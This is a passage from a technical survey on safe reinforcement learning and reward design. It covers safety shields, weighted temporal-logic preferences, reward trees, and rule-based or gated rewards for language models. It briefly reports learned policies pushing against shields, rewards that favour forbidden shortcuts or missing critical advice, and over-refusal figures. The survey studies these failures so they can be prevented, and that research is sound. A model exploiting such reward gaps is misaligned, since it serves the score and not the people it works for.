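Shields can also enforce deadlines. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) compares the time left with the longest time an agent could take to reach its target. If a robot has to reach a ward 240 metres away, its top speed is 1 m/s and disturbances can slow it by 0.2 m/s, the shield has to send it there when 300 seconds remain. Until then, the robot can do whatever earns the most reward. In simulations, an agent that had to visit a moving charger within every 90 steps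 met the requirement in 99.56% of training episodes. With two more moving targets to visit, the figure was 95.2%. Most failures were late arrivals, which the method permits when the agent can't move fast enough. Both agents earned less reward than an unconstrained one because they had to keep leaving the area where they earned it. The method assumes that the agent can immediately move in any direction, and that the limits on its targets' speeds and on disturbances are known.

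### What a safety model costs

Pranger and Könighofer's tool connects shields to standard training software in a few lines of code, which removes much of the engineering work. It also generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds, but a hospital would have to build its own model and write a function that converts the robot's observations into the model's states.

The model can also become too large. Adding one person who could be in any of a thousand positions turns the robot's 4,000 pairs of position and automaton state into 4 million combinations, and adding a second person makes 4 billion. Pranger and Könighofer say their tool is suitable only for small models because it stores every state separately. The usual remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. In a Pac-Man game, for example, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall ignored the coins and modelled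 only the player and the ghost. The hospital could model people only when they are within a few metres of the robot, as long as it assumed that anyone further away could arrive at full speed.

Once the model exists, using the shield takes little computation and memory. On models with up to 87,000 states, Heck and colleagues' shields increased memory use by less than 500 MB and answered at least 700 queries per second on a single processor core, far more than a delivery robot needs if it makes one decision per second.

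### Policies that keep pushing against the shield

The learned reward still favours the shortcut after the shield blocks it, so the policy may keep trying to take it. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a vehicle whose task policy steers towards a hazard on the direct route. The shield brakes, the task policy takes over and steers towards the hazard again, and the vehicle makes little progress. They think this explains why rewards varied so widely in their first experiments.

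The obvious remedy is to penalize the agent each time the shield intervenes. In theory a tiny penalty is enough, whereas without a shield the penalty had to exceed 4 points. If the shield sends the agent down the main corridor instead of the shortcut, choosing A earns the same 5 points as C, minus the penalty, so C is always better.

Shields can complicate training. In a simulated robot task, *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a penalty of 0.01 per shield intervention made no difference, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid triggering the shield so strongly that it did its task badly. This is probably because a cautious shield also interrupts sensible actions near obstacles, so a large penalty teaches the agent to stay away from useful places. The paper also investigates two other methods. One looks further along the intended path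 and replaces a bad action before an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. The other, projection, changes an unsafe action into a nearby safe one.

Goodall and Belardinelli instead give the task policy information about safety during training. Their simplest version adds a learned estimate of future violations to the policy's objective. Two other versions, which change the policy's updates directly, made its behaviour more stable late in training.

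### Removing the shield after training

A policy that never broke a rule behind a shield may break it without one. If a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the policy gets the safe action's reward, training gives the policy no reason to prefer either action. Without the shield, it could choose the unsafe one half the time. With a preemptive shield, the policy never tries the blocked actions, so it never learns how bad they are. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-posed shield has to stay on after training, even if the policy was penalized for unsafe choices, because nothing guarantees that it stopped making them.

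*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses a shield that intervenes when an action appears clearly riskier than what a backup policy would do. The agent receives a penalty for each such action. The paper proves safety guarantees both during training and for the trained policy running without the shield. The second guarantee depends on how well the policy was trained, since a policy that hasn't fully learned to avoid the penalties will still choose some unsafe actions. The method may also earn less reward if the best policy would often trigger the shield.

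For the hospital robot, the shield should stay on, because running it takes few resources and a fall could injure someone. Engineers should also test the policy in a simulator without the shield. If the policy heads for the stairs in many of those runs, an error in the safety model would be enough to cause falls in the hospital. Each blocked action in the shield's log marks a situation in which the learned reward may favour something the hospital forbids, and staff can compare clips of those situations to improve the reward model.

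## Learning preferences inside a logical formula

A shield can keep the robot out of the stairwell, but the reward model still scores the shortcut higher. Weighted signal temporal logic (STL) combines the rule and the preferences in one score. People write an STL formula, and each part gets a positive weight learned from comparisons between behaviours. The formula's weighted satisfaction margin then replaces the reward model's score.

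Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, introduced the idea. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, use a simpler rule, in which the weighted margin of an "and" is

$$r = \min(w_1 r_1,\; w_2 r_2), \qquad w_1, w_2 > 0$$

"Or" takes the larger weighted margin instead. "Always" and "eventually" work like "and" and "or" over time, with a separate weight for each step.

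A positive weight never changes a margin's sign, so the minimum or maximum at every level of the formula has the same sign as it would without weights. Behaviour that satisfies the formula therefore scores above zero, and behaviour that violates it scores below zero, whatever the weights.

Suppose the robot must keep a minimum distance from the stairwell and meet a deadline. The table gives the margins in metres and minutes.

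| Route | Clearance margin | Time margin | Score, equal weights | Score, 4 on clearance and 1 on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | −0.5 | 6 | −0.5 | −2 |

Route D ranks first with equal weights, but route C ranks first whenever the weight on clearance is more than twice the weight on time, as with weights of 4 and 1. A nurse who chooses C over D therefore tells the system that the ratio of clearance weight to time weight is above 2. Route A ranks last under any weights.

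This guarantee covers single runs, not averages. Suppose a fast route scores 4 on nine trips out of ten, but on the tenth a crowd pushes the robot into the stairwell and it scores −2. The average is 3.4, which is higher than C's 2. A designer who trains on the weighted margin should therefore still impose the formula as a constraint.

### Why the weights are easy to misread

A weight of 4 on clearance made the route with less clearance win because, when a run meets both parts of an "and", the score is the smaller of their weighted margins. Raising a part's weight increases its weighted margin, so that part is less likely to determine the score. When a run violates a part, a larger weight makes the violation count for more. In an "or", a larger weight favours that option.

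The original rule, from Mehdipour and colleagues, avoids this reversal. It divides each weight by the total to get that part's share. In an "and", it multiplies the margin of a violated part by the part's share, and the margin of a satisfied part by one minus the share, so a larger weight makes a part matter more in both cases. Under this rule, D ranks first with weights of 4 on clearance and 1 on time, and C ranks first with the weights reversed. Anyone reading a weighted formula therefore needs to know which rule the software uses. The weights also convert between units, here metres and minutes, so their sizes partly reflect the scales of those units. Since people often misread STL even without weights, a hospital should show staff the routes that rank highest under the weights instead of the numbers.

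### Learning drivers' preferences

The 2023 paper tested the method with eight people and two simulated driving scenes, a stop sign and a pedestrian on a crossing. Each participant compared 50 pairs of lawful drives per scene. For each of ten random splits of the data, the program tried 1,000 random sets of weights on 35 pairs and tested the result on the other 15.

The weighted formula predicted 77.0% of unseen choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, predicted 76.7% and 88.7%, and a Bradley–Terry model with a linear score did slightly worse. Learning inside the formula therefore did not reduce accuracy here. But both alternatives used a few hand-made features, so the study doesn't show how a neural reward model would have performed.

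The difference was much larger when Karagulle and colleagues paired lawful stops with unlawful ones, using one participant's data. After training on lawful drives only, the Bradley–Terry model preferred the lawful stop in 40% of pairs and the classifier in 31%. The weighted formula preferred it in every pair, as the proof guarantees. The other two models had the ordinary satisfaction margin as an input, so they could have detected the violations, but training on lawful examples did not teach them to treat a negative margin differently. Adding 50 mixed pairs to the training data raised their scores to 87% and 100%. The guarantee is most valuable when examples of violations are scarce, which is normal for dangerous behaviour.

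Some rules must be changed before weights can affect the ranking. A full stop requires a speed of exactly zero, and the margin of an exact equality is never above zero. Every lawful stop therefore scored zero, and no weights could rank one above another. The researchers replaced the equality with a true-or-false condition worth plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false, which left the other clauses to rank the lawful stops. The robot's *medicine* proposition would need the same treatment because it is also either true or false. For text, where most conditions are true or false, similar methods add up weights on statements about a response.

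Fifty pairs is a small dataset for a reward model, but the researchers found that even this many could overwhelm participants. They also asked the stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods made worse predictions for people who answered less consistently.

### Finding the best weights

Random search can miss the best weights. Later work by Karagulle and colleagues turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. Given enough time, a solver can find the weights that order the most pairs correctly and prove that no others do better. But weights on nested parts of the formula multiply one another, which makes the constraints nonlinear.

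The first step, pruning, removes every part of the calculation whose margin has the opposite sign from the whole formula's. Such a part can't determine the score under any positive weights. The remaining margins all have the same sign, so the second step can take logarithms, which turn products into sums and preserve the order of positive numbers. For violating runs, the method takes logarithms of the sizes and swaps minimum and maximum. With $v = \ln w$, the nurse's choice of C over D becomes

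$$\min(v_1 + \ln 0.5,\; v_2 + \ln 4) > \min(v_1 + \ln 1.5,\; v_2 + \ln 1)$$

The only unknowns are $v_1$ and $v_2$, and integer variables indicate which term is smaller. The inequality holds when $v_1 - v_2 > \ln 2$, the same condition as before.

In a small navigation task with five comparisons, reversing one answer changed the robot's route. The method therefore responds to preferences, but with so few comparisons, one mistaken answer can also change the route.

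The larger test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The logical formula had clauses about starting position, laps completed, lap times, the gap to the car ahead and pit stops. The program learned weights from the final order of the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and then predicted the order in 2025. Accuracy is the share of pairs of cars that the program put in the right order.

| Formula | Retired cars | Training races | 2025 race | 2025 race, random search |
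|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Included | 85.3% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| Without lap times | Included | 90.2% | 64.7% | 78.9% |
| Full | Excluded | 92.9% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| Without lap times | Excluded | 93.9% | 81.7% | 82.5% |

The solver beat the average random search every time on the training races, but only once on the new race. Its worst result came from the formula without lap times, which fitted the training races well but did much worse than random search on the new one. The weights on the remaining clauses probably fitted patterns specific to the three training races. Most clauses have a weight for each of the 53 laps, so each formula has more than 150 weights, enough to overfit three races.

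The evidence is thin because it comes from one test race. The 20 cars form 190 pairs, of which the full formula got 162 right and the shorter one 123, but many pairs share a car, so the results are not independent. The solver also had a four-hour limit and may not have found the best weights. The test also provides little evidence about safety, since some clauses were too loose to exclude any car. One required a position no lower than 20th, which all 20 cars satisfy.

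Karagulle and colleagues also use the weights to infer what wins races. Starting position was the most important factor when they excluded retired cars, and lap times were the most important when they included them. If "most important" just means "has the largest weight", this ranking could be misleading for cars that satisfied every clause, for the reason given above.

### Rankings that no weights can produce

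Fitting weights can fail even with perfect data, because a formula may be unable to express the ranking people want. In an "and" with two parts, only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking of compliant routes. As the ratio rises, any two routes swap order at most once. Four routes make six pairs, so the formula can produce at most seven of the 24 possible rankings.

*Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeating a formula can remove this limit. "$\varphi$ or $\varphi$" has the same logical meaning as $\varphi$, but each copy has its own weights, and the higher-scoring copy sets the overall score. In the paper's example with four signals, the repeated formula can produce all 24 rankings. Joining the copies with "and" adds nothing. Two logically equivalent formulas can therefore differ in the rankings they can produce,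 which an equivalence check won't reveal.

They also give a test for whether a formula can produce every ranking of a given set of behaviours. A realistic navigation formula failed it on 12 similar routes. Failing doesn't rule out any ranking, because the test checks for a particular arrangement of weights that is sufficient but not necessary. The same formula could rank at least 45 suitably chosen signals in every order, but those signals may not be movements a real robot can make.

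Even with repetition, if one compliant route has larger margins than another on every clause at every moment, no positive weights can rank it lower. Suppose nurses dislike medicine arriving long before they need it. A clause that only sets a deadline gives early arrivals a larger margin, so the weights can't express that preference. Someone has to add a clause about arriving too early, whereas a neural reward model could learn the preference from comparisons.

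### Preferences between whole goals

Sometimes people care less about margins than about which tasks the robot completes and in what order. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) presents a way to learn both the goals and the preferences between them. In its example, a bee-like robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The robot's supervisor most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. The worst outcome is pollinating no flowers, only daisies or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips ranks in between, as does pollinating two kinds starting with daisies or orchids, and the supervisor considers these two outcomes incomparable.

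A single numerical reward cannot represent preferences that leave some outcomes unordered, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Rahmani and Fu instead use an automaton that assigns each sequence of events to a rank, together with a partial order that leaves some ranks unordered. A planner can then discard every plan that is worse than another, but a person may still have to choose among those left.

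The supervisor compares pairs of sequences and says whether one is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The algorithm groups the sequences that the supervisor calls equally good and puts the groups in order. It then builds a tree of all the sequences and merges the tree's states one by one, rejecting any merge that would give one state two ranks. Finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is NP-complete. But if the comparisons cover every transition, distinguish every pair of states and determine the order of the ranks, the algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton in polynomial time.

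Learning the automaton takes many comparisons. In simulations of the bee robot where each sequence was compared with half of the others, the algorithm recovered the right automaton in three of ten runs with 100 sequences and nine of ten with 200. Two hundred sequences require at least 10,000 comparisons, or more than 330 hours at two minutes each. Choosing informative pairs would probably reduce this number, but Rahmani and Fu leave that to future work.

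The simulated supervisor also made no mistakes. A single wrong "equally good" answer merges two groups, which could rank the best outcome with the worst. Because the goals themselves come from comparisons, this method has no equivalent of weighted STL's guarantee, so a hospital would still have to write the stairwell rule separately.

### Rewards in the form of decision trees

A decision tree can make a learned reward readable without anyone writing a formula. Each branch tests a condition, such as whether the robot is less than a metre from a person, and each endpoint, called a leaf, gives the reward for that step.

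*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) first uses the comparisons to estimate a score for each whole run. It then spreads the score evenly over the run's steps and gives each leaf of the tree the average score of the steps that fall in it. If a leaf contains 30 steps from a run worth 0.5 per step and 10 from a run worth 0.2 per step, its reward is 0.425. The algorithm adds to the tree the questions that best separate high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones, then prunes those that contribute too little.

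Spreading the score evenly also lets in spurious cues, because everything that happens during a good run earns credit. Using judgments from 62 participants, the method learned good rewards for balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft with about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of human time. It failed on two other tasks. In one, a simulated car had to reach a goal in a random position. The car always started facing right, so most successful clips showed it driving straight ahead. The tree learned to penalise leaving a narrow band around the starting line and to reward facing away from the goal.

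Bewley and Lecue found the fault by reading the tree, which also suggested using more balanced clips to fix it. But they were experts reading their own model, and the participants only compared clips, so the study doesn't show that hospital staff could do the same.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared an improved version with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks. Both learned from 1,000 comparisons generated from a known true reward. The table shows how much performance was lost by using each learned reward instead of the true one, as a share of the gap between an agent using the true reward and one acting at random. A negative number means the learned reward worked better than the true one.

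| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0% | 12% |
| Chase another aircraft | −3% | 4% |
| Approach a runway | 1% | 5% |

These are medians over ten runs, and the trees had about 20 leaves. Both methods still worked well with a quarter of the comparisons or with up to about 20% of the labels wrong, though the network's lead often shrank in those conditions. On two of the tasks, the tree predicted the comparisons better than the network but led to worse flying, so accuracy on comparisons was again a poor predictor of behaviour.

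Bewley and colleagues then examined a 17-leaf tree for the chase. It correctly learned that flying below an altitude of 50 was bad, but it missed the ideal following distance of 20 and used several features that played no part in the true reward. One leaf gave a high reward for being far from the other aircraft, which they traced to a single step in one good flight. The tree penalised flying below the altitude limit but did not forbid it, and the agent still did so in eight of 500 flights.

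### How they compare with a neural reward model

| Method | Comparisons in the tests | What it can express | What a person can read | Direct test against a neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | 35 per driver and scene | Trade-offs between written clauses | The clauses; the weights are easy to misread | None |
| Preference automaton | At least 10,000, simulated | Order of events and incomparable goals | The states, if there are few | None |
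| Reward tree | About 600 from people; 1,000 simulated | Step-by-step rewards on named features | Every branch and leaf | Somewhat worse on three flying tasks |
| Neural reward model | 1,000 simulated in the same flying test | Almost any pattern, including in images and text | Very little | – |

The numbers of comparisons come from different tasks, so they don't show which method needs the least data. A weighted formula probably needs few comparisons because the people who wrote it have already decided what matters. When trees and networks were given the same data, the trees did not clearly need less of it. None of these studies tested whether outsiders could understand the results.

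A weighted formula suits the hospital robot's choice between C and D, where staff agree on what matters and disagree only about how much. Moving considerately around people still needs a reward model, and a tree is worth trying if the robot already measures distances and speeds. If no weights can satisfy some of the comparisons, either someone made a mistake, staff preferred a route that breaks a rule, or the formula lacks a clause for something they care about. Asking staff about those comparisons is an easy way to find out which.

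## Combining rules, checkers and reward models for language models

A weighted formula needs numbers such as a distance or a delay, which can rarely be measured in text. Language model developers therefore mostly write requirements that a response either meets or fails, then decide how the results should affect the reward model's score.

### From exact checks to rubrics

The table runs from the most formal kind of rule to the least.

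| Kind of rule | Example for a chat assistant | What decides whether it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | The final answer equals the reference, or the code passes its unit tests | A program |
| Solver-checked step | Each line of an argument follows from earlier lines | A logic solver, once the line is in logical notation |
| Proposition | "The response contains a short apology" | A judge answering yes or no |
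| Rubric | "Names the warning signs" (3 points), "explains the next step clearly" (2 points) | A judge, usually one criterion at a time |

Propositions and rubrics are only partly symbolic. The rule for combining the answers is exact and can be inspected, but each answer comes from a neural network, as the robot's *medicine* label does. Rubrics are usually looser than propositions, because their criteria can be vague and a language model often writes a new set for every prompt.

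A reward that checks only the final answer gives full credit to a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. *Rubric as Reward* describes a reward that also checks the steps with the solver Z3. The best version solved 51.8% of 166 hard logic problems, 6.6 percentage points above the baseline, a difference of only about 11 problems. Training improved performance on the criteria that a program could check but worsened it on softer ones, such as completeness.

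Exact checks can also reject correct answers, for instance when a model lists the solutions in a different order. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Hybrid Reinforcement* on 750 answers to 250 maths problems, most of which were chosen because their answers are hard to verify.

| Checker | Share of right answers it accepted | Share of accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
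| Strictest rule-based program | 10.1% | 97.5% |
| Best rule-based program | 68.4% | 100% |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 89.3% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 67.7% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 78.5% |

When a rule-based program accepts an answer, the answer is almost certainly right, but the program's rejections are much less reliable. A reward model accepts more of the right answers but also many wrong ones. Because their errors differ, combining them could work better than using either alone.

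### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full method for checking rules with a judge and adding the results to a reward model's score during training. DeepMind's earlier Sparrow chatbot also followed written rules, but its developers used more than 14,000 human-labelled conversations to train a model to detect violations.

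OpenAI started with a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. A written policy specified which requests the assistant should refuse briefly, which it should decline with sympathy, and which it should answer. The total reward for a response $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score. Most features $\phi_i$ are the judge's probabilities that a proposition, such as "the response criticises the user", is true. Others combine several propositions into a class, such as "ideal refusal". Each type of request has 18 to 23 features.

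To fit the weights $w_i$, the team had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these could be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The policy determines their order, so nobody has to rank them by hand. Fitting then minimises the average, over pairs, of

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

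This loss is zero when every better response scores at least one point higher than the worse response it is compared with. Suppose refusing adds 2 points to a response's score, criticising the user subtracts 1.5 and including forbidden content subtracts 2.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Points from rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, polite refusal | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Refusal that criticises the user | 1.5 | +0.5 | 2 |
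| Forbidden content | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank these responses in reverse order. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of request were enough. But the weights are only as large as the synthetic examples require. If the model produced a forbidden response with a helpfulness score of 6 during training, its total would be 4, higher than the polite refusal's.

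The size of the weights mattered in practice too. In tests with a smaller policy, one set of hand-chosen weights produced the ideal refusal style in 2.9% of cases where the assistant should refuse. Making those weights ten times larger raised the share to 67.5%, and fitted weights raised it to 76.7%.

The only human labels used for the rules covered 518 responses, which the researchers marked proposition by proposition to improve the judge's prompts. The judge's accuracy on these responses rose with model size, from 44% for the smallest model, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, to 68%, 75% and 94% for larger ones. Even at 94%, if an ideal refusal depended on six propositions and errors were independent, the judge would get all six right only about two-thirds of the time.

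Researchers on the team then compared three trained models without knowing which had written each response.

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The lead of 1.3 points over the helpfulness-only model is small compared with the margins of error. But 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless, so this test considerably understates the difference in safety. On 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, the judge found no forbidden content in 69% of the helpfulness-only model's responses, 96% of the rule-trained model's, and 99.8% of those from the model trained with human safety labels.

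The human-label baseline depended on how the team collected its comparisons. The baseline's first version refused every harmless test prompt, because only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts included a needless refusal with a low rating. The team had to add such refusals and train again. A rule penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one during training, so it doesn't need such examples.

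### From a sum to a product

For GPT-5, OpenAI used a different way to combine safety and helpfulness. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ measures how well the response follows a written policy, and $h$ measures how helpful it is. A refusal can also have a high $h$ if it gives a reason and offers useful alternatives. A response that severely violates the policy has $s = 0$ and receives no reward, however helpful it is.

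An answer that mildly violates the policy can still get a higher reward than one that complies. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work, and the policy allows only a broad overview. An overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ gets a reward of 0.6, while a slightly too specific answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$ gets 0.63. To prevent this, a developer has to make the safety score fall more steeply or set a cut-off below which the reward is zero.

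Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse or comply, the new model was safer on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on clearly harmful ones. The training examples changed along with the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the product contributed. The judge also scores the response instead of the user's apparent intent. This probably matters more than the product, because an older model gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request sounded technical and refused when the same request sounded suspicious.

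### Extracting rules from preferences

OpenAI's researchers wrote their propositions by hand, whereas *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracts rules from 256 comparisons in a large preference dataset. A reasoning model explains why the preferred response in each pair is better. It then turns its reasoning into general rules and merges the duplicates, which leaves 1–2% of the original list. During training, a small judge model checks each response against every rule. The share of rules that the response meets, multiplied by ten, counts towards the reward along with the reward model's score.

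An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat GPT-4's responses in 21.6% of comparisons after adjustment for length, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline that used the same reward model without rules. On the dataset that supplied the rules, the gain was only about one percentage point. The extracted rules may not explain the whole improvement, because the judge counted a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise. This condition acts as an extra rule that the researchers added by hand.

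The judge was also inconsistent. When Wang and Xiong asked it the same question 100 times with random sampling, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time, compared with just over 50% expected from random answers. The test didn't measure accuracy, which is harder to achieve than consistency.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a separate rubric for each research question. The model earns reward when its rubric gives a higher score to the report people preferred than to the one they rejected. The reward also includes a judge's assessment of the rubric and a penalty for bad formatting.

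Extracted rules can contain spurious cues, like the extra clause about forks in the table-setting study. A developer can delete a rule such as "use lists" only if someone reads it. Developers can feasibly read one merged list, but if each of thousands of questions had a new rubric, they would have to rely on samples.

### Ranking answers within the checker's verdict

When a checker is precise but gives only 0 or 1, a reward model can rank the responses that received the same verdict. Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, does this by giving accepted and rejected answers separate bands of reward. It first groups the answers to a prompt by verdict. Within each group, an answer with reward-model score $r$ gets

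$$\hat r = v - \alpha + 2\alpha\,\frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

where $v$ is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, $\alpha$ is half the width of the band, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the group. The table applies this to four answers with $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Answer | Reward-model score | Check | Score plus check | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
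| Right | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1.1 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

Adding the score to the check ranks a wrong answer above a right one. Making the check worth more than 3 points would fix the ranking for this prompt, but another prompt may have a larger gap between scores. HERO ranks every accepted answer above every rejected one, whatever their scores, as long as $\alpha$ is below 0.5.

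Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems whose answers the checker could verify, with $\alpha = 0.05$. On two sets of hard-to-verify problems, HERO averaged 66.3%, compared with 54.6% for the reward model alone and 57.1% for the checker. On one of these sets, HERO scored 73.2%. Weighted sums of the two signals scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, about the same as the 61.0% for the checker alone, so adding the reward model helped only when its score couldn't override the checker.

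HERO's advantage was smaller under less favourable conditions. With training problems that the checker usually failed to verify, HERO scored 56.5%, against 53.7% for the reward model and 54.2% for the checker. With a weaker starting model trained on verifiable problems, HERO scored 32.6%, the reward model 28.7% and the checker 30.3%. Another language model graded all the answers in these tests, so the scores also depend on its judgment.

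HERO doesn't correct the checker's mistakes. If the rejected answer with a score of 5 was right but in an unusual format, it would still get a reward of 0.1. HERO trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The average here is 0.5, so training makes this right answer less likely, though it discourages the other rejected answer slightly more.

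HERO helps most when the checker rejects every answer to a prompt. The checker alone would give them all the same reward, so GRPO would have no training signal. HERO reinforces the answers that the reward model scores highest, which may include right ones. This may explain why ranking only the rejected answers raised accuracy on the hard-to-verify set from 62.2% to 68.4%, while ranking only the accepted ones raised it to 65.2%. When every answer is rejected, however, the policy update depends entirely on the reward model. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the spread of rewards in the group, which would make a narrow band of rewards count as much as a wide one.

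### How easy criteria can hide a missed critical one

A checklist of several requirements raises the same problem as a single check. The simplest approach is to add up the results. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does this in its RewardAgent system. A language model reads the instruction and decides whether to run each of two checks. One looks for factual differences between two responses and gathers evidence about them. The other writes and runs a short program for each explicit constraint, such as a word limit. The system adds these scores to a reward model's score, with every weight set to 1.

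RewardAgent picked the better of two responses 72.5% of the time across three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for the reward model it was built on. Each check helped mainly in its own area. Removing the constraint programs lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test from 75.5% to 60.4%, and removing the factual check lowered accuracy on a general benchmark from 73.1% to 54.0%.

These results show that the checks add information, but equal weights are fragile. A response that breaks one of four constraints loses only 0.25 points, which would rarely change the choice if the reward model's scores ranged from −5 to 5. Choosing between existing responses is also a weaker test of a reward than training, because training can push a policy toward whatever scores highest.

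Suppose a parent asks an assistant about a baby whose fever needs urgent care. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to get urgent care and 1 point for each of eight easier items. Two of those items, naming the warning signs and giving the emergency number, belong with the urgent advice. Three concern home care and three concern follow-up. Each reward below is the number of points earned divided by the 13 available.

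| Answer | Sum | Gate on urgent advice | All-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the urgent advice, warning signs and emergency number, and nothing else | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Covers all eight easier items but never mentions urgent care | 0.62 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Covers everything except the emergency number | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The long answer without the urgent advice scores higher under the sum than the short answer with it. A higher weight on urgent care would reverse this order, but only until someone added more easy items. The gate counts the other points only if the answer contains the urgent advice. With all-or-nothing groups, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. This also puts the short answer ahead of the long one, but it penalizes a missing phone number as much as missing urgent advice.

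Grouping items also changes how much reward the policy gains from improving each one. Suppose the policy currently gives the urgent advice in 10% of its answers and each of the two related items in 90%, independently. Under the sum, a small increase in how often it gives the urgent advice raises the expected reward five times as much as the same increase for a related item. Within an all-or-nothing group, it raises the expected reward nine times as much, because the related items earn nothing without the urgent advice, which is usually missing.

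### Gates in practice

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built a gate for questions about images. Their method, RLR3, labels each criterion as essential or additional and sends it to the most exact checker available. If the criterion concerns a value, such as a time shown on a clock, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value or the image, so it can't easily fill in an answer that the response never gave. A judge handles the remaining criteria.

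The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum of all the criteria. On 15 benchmarks, RLR3 averaged 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2% with three different training datasets, compared with 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4% for training on exact checks of the final answer. The two methods differed in their criteria and checkers as well as the zeroing rule, so the rule's own contribution is unknown. All the scores are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the checkpoints that did best on these same benchmarks.

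RLR3's gate can be too strict because Yu and colleagues rescale scores within each group of responses. They do this to spread out scores that bunch together near the top, as scores for copied text often do. If all the responses to a prompt pass the threshold on an essential criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose one response scores 0.97 on two essential criteria and the others score 0.99 on both. Its scores both become 0.5, which counts as partly meeting two essential criteria, so its reward falls to zero.

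Other recent systems differ in which failures they let a response make up for. *QUBRIC* (2026) adds weighted criteria for safety, factual accuracy and format to question-specific criteria, so a good answer to the question can compensate for a safety failure. *V-Rubrics* (2026) adds up the positive criteria but withholds credit when the judge confirms a listed mistake. In *VeriGate* (2026), which combines a checker's verdict on a whole solution with scores for its individual steps, using the verdict as a gate worked better than adding it to the score of every step.

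### Testing how to combine the criteria

The clearest evidence on sums comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which keeps the criteria fixed and changes how they become a reward. Its main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, and a language model judged the responses on two measures. "Coverage" is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

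| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
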